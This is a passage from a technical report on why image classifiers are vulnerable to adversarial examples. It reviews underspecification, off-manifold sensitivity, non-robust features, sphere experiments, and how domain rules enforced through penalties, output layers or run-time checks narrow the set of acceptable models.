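$$\sigma_0 \sqrt{\frac{2kl}{m}}.$$

The standard choice is $\sigma_0 = 1/\sqrt{d}$, which gives an upper limit of 0.95 in the example where the lower limit was 0.47. Starting with weights one tenth as large divides both limits by ten. Training can still fit the data, because it can change the weights within the subspace.

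$L_2$ regularization has a similar effect. It adds a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. At each step, the penalty multiplies the leftover part of every weight vector by $1 - \gamma\lambda$, where $\gamma$ is the step size. The training data do not offset this shrinkage, so after $T$ steps only a fraction $(1-\gamma\lambda)^T$ of the leftover part remains. With $\gamma = 0.02$ and $\lambda = 0.005$, 37% remains after 10,000 steps and 0.7% after 50,000. The penalty also shrinks the useful weights, but the training examples counteract this.

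Where the data don't determine the weights, both remedies favor small ones. Training then returns a less fragile model from the near-optimal set, although fragile models remain in the hypothesis space.

Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights on a three-layer network, using random points from a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space and MNIST digits projected onto their 32 main directions. After training, they attacked 200 random points with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that takes repeated small steps along the gradient. Networks with smaller starting weights in the first layer withstood larger changes, both when the attack was perpendicular to the data and when it could go in any direction. Attacks confined to the data subspace were almost as effective as before, so smaller starting weights remove only the sensitivity that comes from unused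 directions. The projection also made the digits satisfy the theory's main assumption exactly, which unprojected digits do not.

### Equally accurate models with different weak points

If the leftover weights are random, two networks that start from different random seeds should have different weak points. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (Melamed and Caruana, 2023) proves this for the same kind of two-layer network. It measures the cosine similarity between the two networks' perpendicular gradients at the same input, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity is at most of the order of $1/\sqrt{l}$, so with 700 unused directions it would be around 0.04. The two networks therefore respond to almost unrelated small changes, even though they learn from the same data.

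Melamed and Caruana used this result to find the words that a text classifier relies on. They retrained the classifier several times, excluded words with unusually large gradients, and looked for words whose gradients agreed across the copies. For a negative film review, this method found phrases such as "poor story", whereas choosing the words with the largest gradients gave mostly neutral ones. These few examples only illustrate the method, but they suggest that agreement between copies can help separate what a model learned from the data from the effects of its random start.

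D'Amour and colleagues obtained a related result for data with no unused directions. They analysed a random-feature model, a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and fixed, so that training sets only the output weights. The inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in all $d$ dimensions, and the correct answer is a linear function of the input. When there are more neurons than training examples, many settings of the output weights fit every example exactly, and training finds the setting with the smallest weights.

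In the limit where the numbers of examples, neurons and dimensions grow together in fixed proportions, two models with independent random first layers have the same error on the training distribution. However, their predictions agree little more than this shared accuracy requires.

This is why a small shift can harm one model and barely affect the other. D'Amour and colleagues added the same shift to every test input. The shift was much shorter than the inputs, yet it roughly tripled the targeted model's mean squared error. Simulations with 80 input dimensions, averaged over 50 runs, matched the calculation.

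This result shows that underspecification can produce weak points even when the data fill the whole input space, because having more adjustable weights than examples also leaves a model's behaviour undetermined. Preferring small weights does not always remove these weak points, since this procedure already selects the smallest output weights that fit the data. Every model it returns is vulnerable to some shift, and training again with new random features only changes which shift that is. The analysis covers average error under one shift applied to all inputs, whereas adversarial attacks on classifiers usually tailor the change to each input.

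An adversarial example made for one model often fools another model with a different architecture and different training examples. This would rarely happen if models' weak points came only from what training leaves to chance.

### Do real perturbations point away from the data?

Researchers had measured the direction of adversarial changes before these proofs. Real data probably lie near a curved surface, called the data manifold, rather than in a flat subspace. This surface has far fewer dimensions than the input space. Directions that lead away from it are called off-manifold, and the number of independent off-manifold directions is the codimension.

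Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to distinguish two concentric circles of radius 1 and 3, using 1,000 points from each. Every point also had extra coordinates, all set to zero. They attacked the networks with a single step along the gradient, then measured the angle between each adversarial change and the directions perpendicular to the circle. The last column below, calculated for this report as a comparison, gives the share of random directions that would fall within the same angle.

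| Codimension | Adversarial changes within 10° of perpendicular | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

When the codimension is low, the adversarial changes are far closer to perpendicular to the circle than chance would predict. At a codimension of 500, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular, so the result is uninformative. The low-codimension result is also hard to interpret, because the direction from one circle towards the other is perpendicular to the circle. An attack that moves towards the other class therefore also counts as off-manifold. At a codimension of 1, the direction towards the other circle is the only perpendicular one.

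In the same experiment, the networks became steadily less robust as Khoury and Hadfield-Menell added empty coordinates, although the circles and the distance between them stayed the same. But a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, classified the same adversarial examples almost perfectly. A change in the empty coordinates adds the same amount to the squared distance from every training example, so it can't alter which example is closest. The sensitivity therefore depends on how the learning method treats the empty coordinates, as well as on how many there are.

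Khoury and Hadfield-Menell fooled a nearest-neighbour classifier on MNIST with an attack designed for it, but the altered digits began to look like digits of the wrong class. The changes had therefore become relevant to the answer.

They also tested whether adversarial training would fill the gap. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered inputs. On points from two parallel planes, changes smaller than those used in training could still fool the model, and the changes needed became smaller as the codimension grew. Increasing the number of training points from 450 to 6,498 helped, but a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 points was still more robust. Adversarial training fell short partly because, as the codimension grows, the neighbourhoods of a fixed number of training points cover a vanishing share of the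 region near the manifold.

### The dimpled manifold

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) extended the geometric account to natural images. In this account, training first brings the decision boundary very close to the data manifold, then bends it into shallow dimples so that each example is on the correct side. An input can therefore cross the boundary by moving a tiny distance off the manifold, even though the nearest example of another class along the manifold is far away.

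To test this, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it. They then ran three kinds of PGD attack, one free to move in any direction, one restricted to moving along the approximate manifold, and one restricted to moving away from it. The table compares the two restricted attacks with the unrestricted one. The third column, calculated from the dimensions, shows how much further an attack along the manifold would have to go if the classifier were equally sensitive in every direction.

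| Images | Manifold dimensions | Expected with equal sensitivity | Attack along the manifold | Attack off the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 7.0 times | 3.6 times | 1.03 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 4.9 times | 6.2 times | 1.01 times |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 6.5 times | 5.7 times | 1.02 times |

Attackers who stay off the manifold need changes barely larger than they would with no restriction, but those who stay on it need much larger ones. Shamir and colleagues also found that changes along the manifold tended to make visual sense for the smaller images. For example, one change meant to turn a plane into a ship coloured the grass blue like the sea. The off-manifold changes looked like noise.

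The third column, however, suggests a more modest reading. An attack confined to 16 of 784 dimensions has fewer weak directions to combine, so it would have to change the input more even if the classifier were equally sensitive in every direction. The measured distances are fairly close to what equal sensitivity would predict, and exceed it only for CIFAR-10. The networks do not seem to be much more sensitive per direction off the manifold than on it. But they have not become insensitive off the manifold, and there are so many off-manifold directions that their combined effect dominates. Leftover random weights would produce roughly this pattern.

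The manifold is also only an approximation. In CIFAR-10, the average distance between an image and its reconstruction was 7.9, while the unrestricted attack needed a change of only about 0.3. The autoencoders for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were each limited to two classes of image.

The two accounts differ on the role of training. Shamir and colleagues argue that training builds up steep off-manifold gradients, because a steeper slope lets the boundary separate neighbouring examples with shallower dimples. In the setting that Melamed and colleagues later analysed, training cannot change the perpendicular weights, so they keep their starting values. Small starting weights would be enough to prevent the sensitivity if it only came from those weights, but training could restore it if the sensitivity helped to fit the data. When Shamir and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance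 from the test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. This suggests that training adds to the sensitivity, although the distance was already small at the start.

Later measurements broadly support the off-manifold view. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) reports that the directions along which the training data vary most contribute very little to adversarial changes. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026), removing a set of directions calculated from the trained network from the adversarial changes cut the attacks' success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.42%. The network is therefore vulnerable along directions specific to its structure, but the experiment didn't test whether they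 lead off the manifold.

An image can also have many adversarial directions. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports 50 mutually perpendicular ones for each of 100 CIFAR-10 images. A single weakness can produce that many. Even a linear classifier, which has only one most sensitive direction, has 50 perpendicular adversarial directions if the attacker may take a step √50, or about seven, times as long as the shortest successful one.

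### Curved data and deeper networks

The proof that perpendicular weights never change depends on the data lying in a flat, linear subspace. On a curved manifold, a direction that leads away from the data at one point may run along the data at another. At the top of a circle, "up" is perpendicular to the curve, but at the side, "up" runs along the curve. Examples from the side therefore change the weights that determine sensitivity at the top. Melamed and colleagues pose the curved case as an open problem and describe their result as the special case in which the perpendicular directions are the same everywhere. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) later reused their result about unchanged weights, again for a two-layer network and data in a linear subspace.

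Part of the argument still applies to curved data. The concentric circles are curved, but both lie in a flat plane, so gradient descent never changes the first-layer weights on the empty coordinates. In real images, the low-variance directions are only nearly empty. Training does change the weights there, but slowly, and it may end before they have changed much.

Part of the two-layer result also holds for deeper networks. In any fully connected network, a gradient-descent update to a first-layer neuron is a multiple of the input, whatever the later layers do, so that layer's perpendicular weights keep their starting values. The formula for the gradient's length no longer applies, because training also changes the later layers, which can amplify or dampen the effect of those weights. Melamed and colleagues trained all the layers of a five-layer network on seven points along a line. The decision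 boundary passed close to the points in the direction perpendicular to the line. With smaller starting weights or $L_2$ regularization, the boundary became almost perpendicular to the line, and so much harder to reach by moving away from the data. This matches the two-layer theory, but seven points in a plane are much simpler data than photographs.

The proof also doesn't cover convolutional networks or optimizers such as Adam, both of which are common in image classification. A convolutional network applies the same weights to many small patches of an image, so a weight direction stays unused only if no patch varies along it. Adam and similar optimizers rescale each coordinate of an update separately, which can push the weights out of the data subspace unless the unused directions coincide with individual coordinates.

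## Is underspecification the whole explanation of adversarial examples?

Many attacks transfer, meaning an adversarial example made for one model also fools another. Random starting weights cannot explain this, because they give each network different weak points. Either the shared weak points reflect something in the data, or training tends to give different models the same ones.

### Fragile features that help accuracy

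Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the cause is in the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that computes a number from the input. With labels $y$ of 1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0$. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can reverse the correlation with changes inside the perturbation budget:

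$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \eta} y f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0.$$

Suppose a classifier must tell dogs from cats using two measurements. "Shape" averages 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1. "Texture" averages 0.1 for dogs and −0.1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference in texture is tiny but consistent. If the measurements vary independently and follow bell curves, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its average for dogs divided by its variance. It computes shape + 40 × texture and labels the animal a dog if the result is positive.

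This classifier is right 98.7% of the time, while one that uses only shape is right 84.1%. But an attacker who moves texture by 0.2 towards the wrong class shifts the score by 8, and accuracy falls to 9%. The same change to shape would lower the shape-only classifier's accuracy only to 79%. The conflict between accuracy and robustness is structural, because every model with nearly the best accuracy must use texture.

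Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such features. They trained an ordinary network, chose a random target class for each training photograph, and altered the photograph slightly so that the network assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the photograph with the target class, so a photograph that still looked like a dog might carry the label "cat". They trained a new network on these altered photographs alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

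| Training photographs | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed target class for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Leftover random weights cannot explain the new network's 63.3% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, where guessing would give 10%. The alterations must contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class. If they only exploited directions in which real photographs never vary, the network could learn to recognise the alterations, but this would not help it classify unaltered photographs.

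One objection is that an attack may also change visible features slightly, and the new network could learn from those changes. Ilyas and colleagues cite a reply by Gabriel Goh, who found that this leakage accounts for a small amount of the accuracy. The last row of the table is more direct evidence against the objection. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that relies on visible features will learn to call dogs cats and will misclassify clean photographs of dogs. The new network was still right 43.7% of the time.

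### Useful features may not be necessary

The relabelling experiment shows that fragile features carry information about the label, but it doesn't show that robust features lack this information. If shape in the example had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, shape alone would separate dogs from cats almost perfectly. A model could then ignore texture with almost no loss of accuracy, and any reliance on texture would be a case of underspecification. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar case, in which many classifiers are perfectly accurate and one of them is also perfectly robust, but standard training returns a fragile one.

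They also tried removing the fragile features by training ordinary networks on new images that kept only the features used by a robust network. These networks were less vulnerable but also less accurate on natural photographs, as *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) points out. The loss of accuracy suggests that the fragile features were not fully redundant, but this is weak evidence because rebuilding the images may have removed other useful information.

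The gain in robustness was also smaller than it first appeared. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the procedure and tested the networks with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. In one case, robust accuracy was 12.4% at a budget of 4/255. If fragile features in the data were the only source of sensitivity, removing them should have helped much more, although the procedure may not have removed them all.

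Some adversarial examples behave as if they come from weights that the training data did not determine. In another reply to Ilyas and colleagues, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer between networks. A network trained on them did not learn to classify clean images well. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have causes other than non-robust features.

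### Why attacks transfer

If different networks learn the same fragile features, an attack on those features should work on all of them. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabelled photographs with alterations made for a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from these photographs were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Shared features would produce this pattern, but so would a general similarity to ResNet-50, and five architectures are too few to distinguish the two explanations.

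Li and colleagues compared the effects of architecture and training method. They trained networks with labels and with three methods that learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar internal representations to two altered copies of one picture. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove added noise. Li and colleagues then added a linear classifier to each network.

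Attacks transferred well between three different architectures trained on labels, but poorly between two ResNet-50 networks when one was trained on labels and the other by contrastive learning. In this experiment, a shared training method mattered more for transfer than a shared architecture.

This result fits a broader version of the underspecification account. The data may not determine a model's weak points, while a given training method produces similar ones each time. Attacks would then transfer between models trained by that method, even with different random seeds. The comparison is imperfect because networks trained by different methods also differ in accuracy and may not belong to the same near-optimal set.

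Li and colleagues go further and argue that non-robust features are not really useful. They used each of the four methods to train networks on images containing only non-robust features or only robust ones, then divided the accuracy by what the same method achieved with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio was 0.31 for non-robust features and 0.79 for robust ones. However, training without labels does little to make a network learn a faint pattern that matters only for predicting labels. The low ratio shows that networks trained this way fail to use non-robust features, but a network trained on labels still gets predictive information from them.

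### Errors on the data manifold

Unused directions cannot explain adversarial examples that stay on the data manifold, because real inputs vary along it. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) reports that a search restricted to the manifold can find such examples, and that robustness to them is closely related to ordinary accuracy. This makes sense, because an on-manifold adversarial example is a realistic input that the model gets wrong, close to one it gets right.

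Even very rare errors can be close to most inputs. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it with PGD, moving the altered point back onto its sphere after every step. On the inner sphere, the nearest error the attack found was 0.18 away on average. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

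Gilmer and colleagues prove that errors must be close in this problem, whatever the model. If a model gets a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a bell-curve variable exceeds with probability $\mu$. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million gives 0.23. Errors that are 100,000 times rarer are only about twice as far away. The reason is that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any given equator. Even if all the errors form a single cap around one pole, a cap covering 1% of the sphere reaches nearly to the equator, and so comes close to most points.

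The theorem makes a small error rate dangerous, but it does not explain why the errors occur. A simpler network in the same study shows how underspecification can produce them. Its decision boundary consists of the points where

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1,$$

where the $z_i$ are the input's coordinates after a rotation and training determines the coefficients $\alpha_i$. The network is perfect only if every coefficient lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. After training on one million examples, it made no errors on 20 million random points, yet at least 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside this range.

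A typical point spreads its length fairly evenly over all the coordinates, so errors from coefficients that are too high cancel errors from those that are too low. The score is right as long as the average coefficient is about right. An attacker can prevent this cancellation by moving the point towards coordinates whose coefficients are wrong in the same direction. The coefficients are therefore underspecified even when there are no unused directions, because many settings are almost perfectly accurate but only some are free of adversarial examples.

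More data solved the problem. When the same network was trained on 50 million examples, every coefficient ended up in the correct range. Prior knowledge could also solve it. A modeller who knew that only the distance from the centre matters could require all the coefficients to be equal, which would rule out the fragile settings.

However, when Gilmer and colleagues started the network from a perfect solution, further training lowered its average loss but raised its worst-case loss, and adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps.

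The geometric limit explains much less about real images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits, yet the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was 6.59. For a real network that got 0.7% of the digits wrong, that distance was only 1.3. The network was therefore far more sensitive to small changes than its error rate required.

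### Too few examples

The simpler sphere network needed more examples to become robust than to become accurate. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, prove that such a gap can exist whatever the training algorithm or type of model, and report a similar gap in experiments on images. Their proof uses two classes whose inputs form overlapping bell-shaped clouds. According to *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how training data affect robustness, the number of examples needed for ordinary accuracy on these classes does not depend on $d$, the number of input values, but the number needed for equal accuracy under attack grows as $\sqrt{d}$. Images with four times as many values would then need about twice as many examples to reach the same accuracy under attack.

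The gap can arise because a classifier trained on few examples has a small error in the weight it gives to each input value. An attacker can make these errors add up, as with the toy classifier's unused weights, and the total grows with the number of input values.

Schmidt and colleagues' argument is also about a lack of information. A small training set is enough to find an accurate classifier but not to determine which accurate classifier is robust. More data from the same source would help here, though not in the case of unused directions. But a shortage of examples can't explain every attack that transfers between models, because two models trained on separate samples should have mostly different errors in their weights.

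### Images that a network accepts as a cat

A more recent explanation starts from images that look nothing like real ones. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) study a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class, which is the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample the manifold for "cat", they start with random noise and change it step by step along the gradient that raises the network's confidence in "cat", keeping the pixel values within the valid range, until confidence passes 90%.

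They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy, using the participation ratio

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction. If the samples vary equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is $k$. For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% accuracy, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of a single class, it was about 10. A second estimate, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20 for photographs and at least 500 for the network's set.

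CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, gave a similar result. Salvatore and colleagues sampled images that CLIP matched closely to a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom". The participation ratio of these images was over 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs, and it was about as high when a meaningless string of letters replaced the phrase. The effect therefore does not require training on fixed class labels.

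Salvatore and colleagues argue that if the "cat" set almost fills the space of images, every picture of a dog must be close to it. They support this with a model in which the set is an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions, placed at random in a space of $D$ dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{d/6} - R\Big\}^2,$$

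where $R$ is the ellipsoid's effective radius. With $D = 3{,}072$, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

Dimension is the variable in the ellipsoid model, so the model shows that a higher dimension can cause a smaller distance. But a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel value allows a change of at most 1.7 in a CIFAR-10 image. The model therefore predicts the right direction for the effect but doesn't explain changes as small as real adversarial ones.

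The evidence from real networks is correlational. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had perceptual manifolds of lower dimension, though even the most robust had a participation ratio, a measure of dimension, of about 250. Salvatore and colleagues did not test whether lowering the dimension of a network's perceptual manifold improves its robustness. Adversarial training, which is used for many robust networks, could have caused both the higher robust accuracy and the lower dimension. The relationship is also loose, since a network with 43% robust accuracy had a participation ratio of 3,016 for "frog", almost as high as that of a network with no robustness.

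The sampling method may create part of the correlation. Salvatore and colleagues used a million samples, and a million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. The standard network's ratio is almost the same because a tiny change to the noise makes the network confident, so its samples remain mostly noise. A robust network requires larger changes, which can make its samples more alike and lower the ratio. The participation ratio may therefore partly measure sensitivity, in which case it cannot independently explain why networks are sensitive.

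The results still fit the underspecification account. The training photographs vary in relatively few directions and include no noise images labelled "not a cat", so the data do not determine how a network classifies noise. But random starting weights are unlikely to be the whole reason networks accept noise, because the standard networks tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and CLIP, all do so readily.

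### More pixels, smaller changes

If sensitivity comes from combining many directions, larger images should be easier to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues tested this in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) by shrinking the same photographs to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. They trained 192 networks, covering three image collections, four architectures and four training or defence methods at each size.

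They measured the size of each attack by its mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per pixel value, and found the MSE needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each image size, this MSE was about 6 times smaller at 400 × 400 pixels than at 64 × 64 on photographs of food. It was about 15 times smaller on photographs of seeds, and more than 20 times smaller on AI-generated images that the network had to match to their generator.

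These figures describe the change to each pixel value. The larger images have 39 times as many values, so the total change in the $\ell_2$ norm grew by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.6. Larger images are therefore easier to attack in that each pixel needs to change less, even though the total change needed is larger.

Theorems like Gilmer and colleagues' can explain the trend only if the inputs of each class spread widely over the space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated that real image classes occupy a share of the space that shrinks at least exponentially as the number of pixel values grows. When classes are this small, the theorem they examined gives no useful prediction.

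Neighbouring pixels in a large photograph are usually similar, so increasing the resolution adds many directions in which the data barely vary. Unused directions could therefore explain the trend. Fragile features could explain it too, because larger images contain more fine detail that helps with classification. The effect was strongest for identifying image generators, a task that may depend on faint traces, which is slight evidence for the fragile-features explanation. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

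### What underspecification can explain

The possible causes differ in what they imply for a second model, for extra data and for accuracy.

| Source of sensitivity | Do attacks transfer? | Would more data from the same source help? | Does removing it cost accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights in unused directions | Rarely | No | No |
| A training method's shared tendency in unused directions | Often | No | No |
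| Too few training examples | Mostly between models trained on the same examples | Yes | No |
| Useful but fragile features | Often | No | Yes, unless other features carry the same information |

Random starting weights, shared tendencies of training and too few examples all involve underspecification, because in each case the training data also allow an equally accurate model that is less sensitive. Underspecification can therefore explain attacks that don't transfer, some of those that do, and the rare on-manifold errors in the sphere experiment. It cannot explain why a network trained only on altered, relabelled photographs can classify clean ones, because that requires fragile features that carry real information.

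None of these experiments measures how much each source contributes to an ordinary network's sensitivity. The relabelling experiment suggests that fragile features are an important source, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that they are not the only one. As with the surgical ink, a constraint that ruled out fragile features could lower accuracy.

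## How does a domain rule narrow the set of acceptable models?

A domain rule is a statement that any acceptable model should satisfy, based on knowledge of the subject rather than on the training labels. For example, the rule "every cat is an animal" means that a classifier that labels a photograph "cat" should also label it "animal". Requiring models to satisfy the rule as well as be accurate excludes accurate models that break the rule.

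Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of functions in the hypothesis space that obey the rule, and let $S(f)$ be the sensitivity of $f$. The acceptable models are those in the intersection $\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) \cap \mathcal{C}$, where $\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)$ is the near-optimal set. Every model in the intersection also belongs to the near-optimal set. So, if the intersection is not empty,

$$\min_{\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} S \;\le\; \min_{\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)\cap\mathcal{C}} S \;\le\; \max_{\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)\cap\mathcal{C}} S \;\le\; \max_{\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} S.$$

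The last inequality means that adding a rule cannot raise the highest sensitivity among the acceptable models, and the first means that it cannot reduce the lowest. A rule only removes models, so it can reduce sensitivity only by removing fragile ones.

The worst-case sensitivity in the near-optimal set does not determine which model training returns, so a rule can lower the worst case and still make the model in use more sensitive. Suppose the set contains three models with sensitivities of 1, 5 and 9, and training without the rule returns the model with sensitivity 1. If the rule excludes that model and the one with sensitivity 9, the worst case falls from 9 to 5, but the sensitivity of the model in use rises from 1 to 5.

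The intersection may also be empty. In a structural conflict over surgical ink, for example, no near-optimal model obeys the rule "ignore the ink". The developer must then give up the rule or accept a larger error by choosing a model outside the near-optimal set. Some of those models may be more sensitive to small input changes than any model in the set.

### Rules that leave the attack open

The number of models a rule excludes matters little, as the toy classifier with 100 unused coordinates shows. Suppose training can also choose the weight on $x_0$, the one informative coordinate. Every accurate classifier gives $x_0$ a positive weight, because a negative weight would misclassify every example. The rule "the informative weight is positive" therefore excludes half of the hypothesis space but none of the near-optimal set, so the attack works as well as before.

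The rule "ignore the unused coordinates" sets the other 100 weights to zero, which blocks the attack. A rule that covers only 50 of them gives partial protection. If the weights have size 0.3, the attacker must move each of the remaining 50 coordinates by just over 0.067 to flip the answer, instead of moving all 100 by just over 0.033 each.

A domain rule reduces a model's sensitivity only if it limits how the output changes along input directions that an attacker can use. The rule "cat implies animal" does this indirectly at best. It forbids the model from labeling an input "cat" without also labeling it "animal", so an attacker who wants a motorbike to pass as a cat must also make it pass as an animal, but the model can still give wrong answers that obey the rule.

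### Where the rule holds

A developer can add a penalty to the training loss for breaking the rule. *Can Domain Knowledge Alleviate Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers?* (Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2020) does this for classifiers that can give one image several labels. The penalty is the average violation on the training examples, some of which have no labels, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. This constraint is soft, so training balances violations against accuracy and may leave some violations. Melacci and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that the rule holds away from the training data.

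For the toy classifier, such a penalty would not help against the attack, because the unused weights do not affect the outputs at the training points. A rule enforced only on training points can therefore leave the same weights unconstrained as the labels do. To constrain them, the penalty must apply to the weights themselves or to outputs at inputs that differ from the training data.

A hard constraint builds the rule into the model. For "cat implies animal", a final layer could compute a raw score for each label and report the larger of the two as the animal score. The animal score would then be at least as high as the cat score for every input, including adversarial ones. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) lists several more general designs, such as the Semantic Probabilistic Layer, that enforce logical rules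 in a dedicated layer. Other architectures, such as monotone and symmetric ones, restrict how the output can change with the input.

A run-time check rejects outputs that break the rule without changing the model, so it narrows the set of outputs that the system accepts but not the set of models. Melacci and colleagues calculate the violation for each new input and reject the input if the violation exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that it rejected 10% of ordinary validation examples, which is a drawback.

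| Method | Where the rule holds | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty during training | Approximately, on the training points | Violations on other inputs |
| Architecture or output layer | On every input | Wrong answers that obey the rule |
| Run-time check | On accepted outputs, to within the threshold | Wrong answers that obey the rule, and rejection of ordinary inputs |

A hard constraint built into a model's output layer can make a run-time check for the same rule useless. Suppose an attack on a photograph of a motorbike raises the raw cat score to 0.9 and leaves the raw animal score at 0.05. These scores break the rule that every cat is an animal, so a check on them could reject the input. But the output layer raises the reported animal score to 0.9, and the false cat passes. Melacci and colleagues prefer soft constraints partly for this reason, since their check works only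 if inputs far from the training data produce violations.

Another weakness of "if A, then B" rules is that they hold whenever A is false. For example, an attacker can lower a real cat's cat score to zero without breaking the rule "cat implies animal". Melacci and colleagues therefore also require at least one label to apply, and they recommend giving more weight in the check to rules that favour active labels.

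### Turning a rule into a penalty

A logical rule is either true or false, but gradient descent needs a quantity that changes gradually. Fuzzy logic provides one by allowing degrees of truth between 0 and 1. A t-norm is a function that extends "and" to these intermediate values, and the product t-norm multiplies them.

"Cat implies animal" fails when the image shows a cat and not an animal. Write $a$ for the cat score and $c$ for the animal score. Under the product t-norm, the penalty is

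$$a(1-c).$$

A cat score of $a = 0.9$ and an animal score of $c = 0.2$ give a penalty of $a(1 - c) = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72$. Gradient descent reduces the penalty by raising the animal score, where the gradient has magnitude $a = 0.9$, and lowering the cat score, where it has magnitude $1 - c = 0.8$. Either change could repair the violation by itself, since raising the animal score to 0.9 cuts the penalty to 0.09 and lowering the cat score to 0.1 cuts it to 0.08. The first repair is right if the photograph shows a cat and the second if it shows a motorbike, but the penalty contains no information about which it shows.

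A model can satisfy a rule without learning what the rule was meant to teach. In *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues removed the labels from all training images of the digit 6 and supplied a rule instead. If the network classifies an image as a 9 after a half turn, it should classify the original as a 6. With DL2, an existing method for turning rules into penalties, the network tended to satisfy the rule by not classifying the turned images as 9s, and so did not learn to recognise a 6. Li and colleagues added variables that learn which part of the rule should hold for each image, and reached 98.8% accuracy, comparable to training with all the labels. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes this kind of trivial satisfaction as a particular problem when rules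 provide most of the supervision.

Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, found that the penalty's weight $\lambda$ has a large influence and is hard to tune. Melacci and colleagues chose the value that gave the best classification performance in cross-validation, which protects accuracy but not necessarily robustness.

### One rule, five gradients

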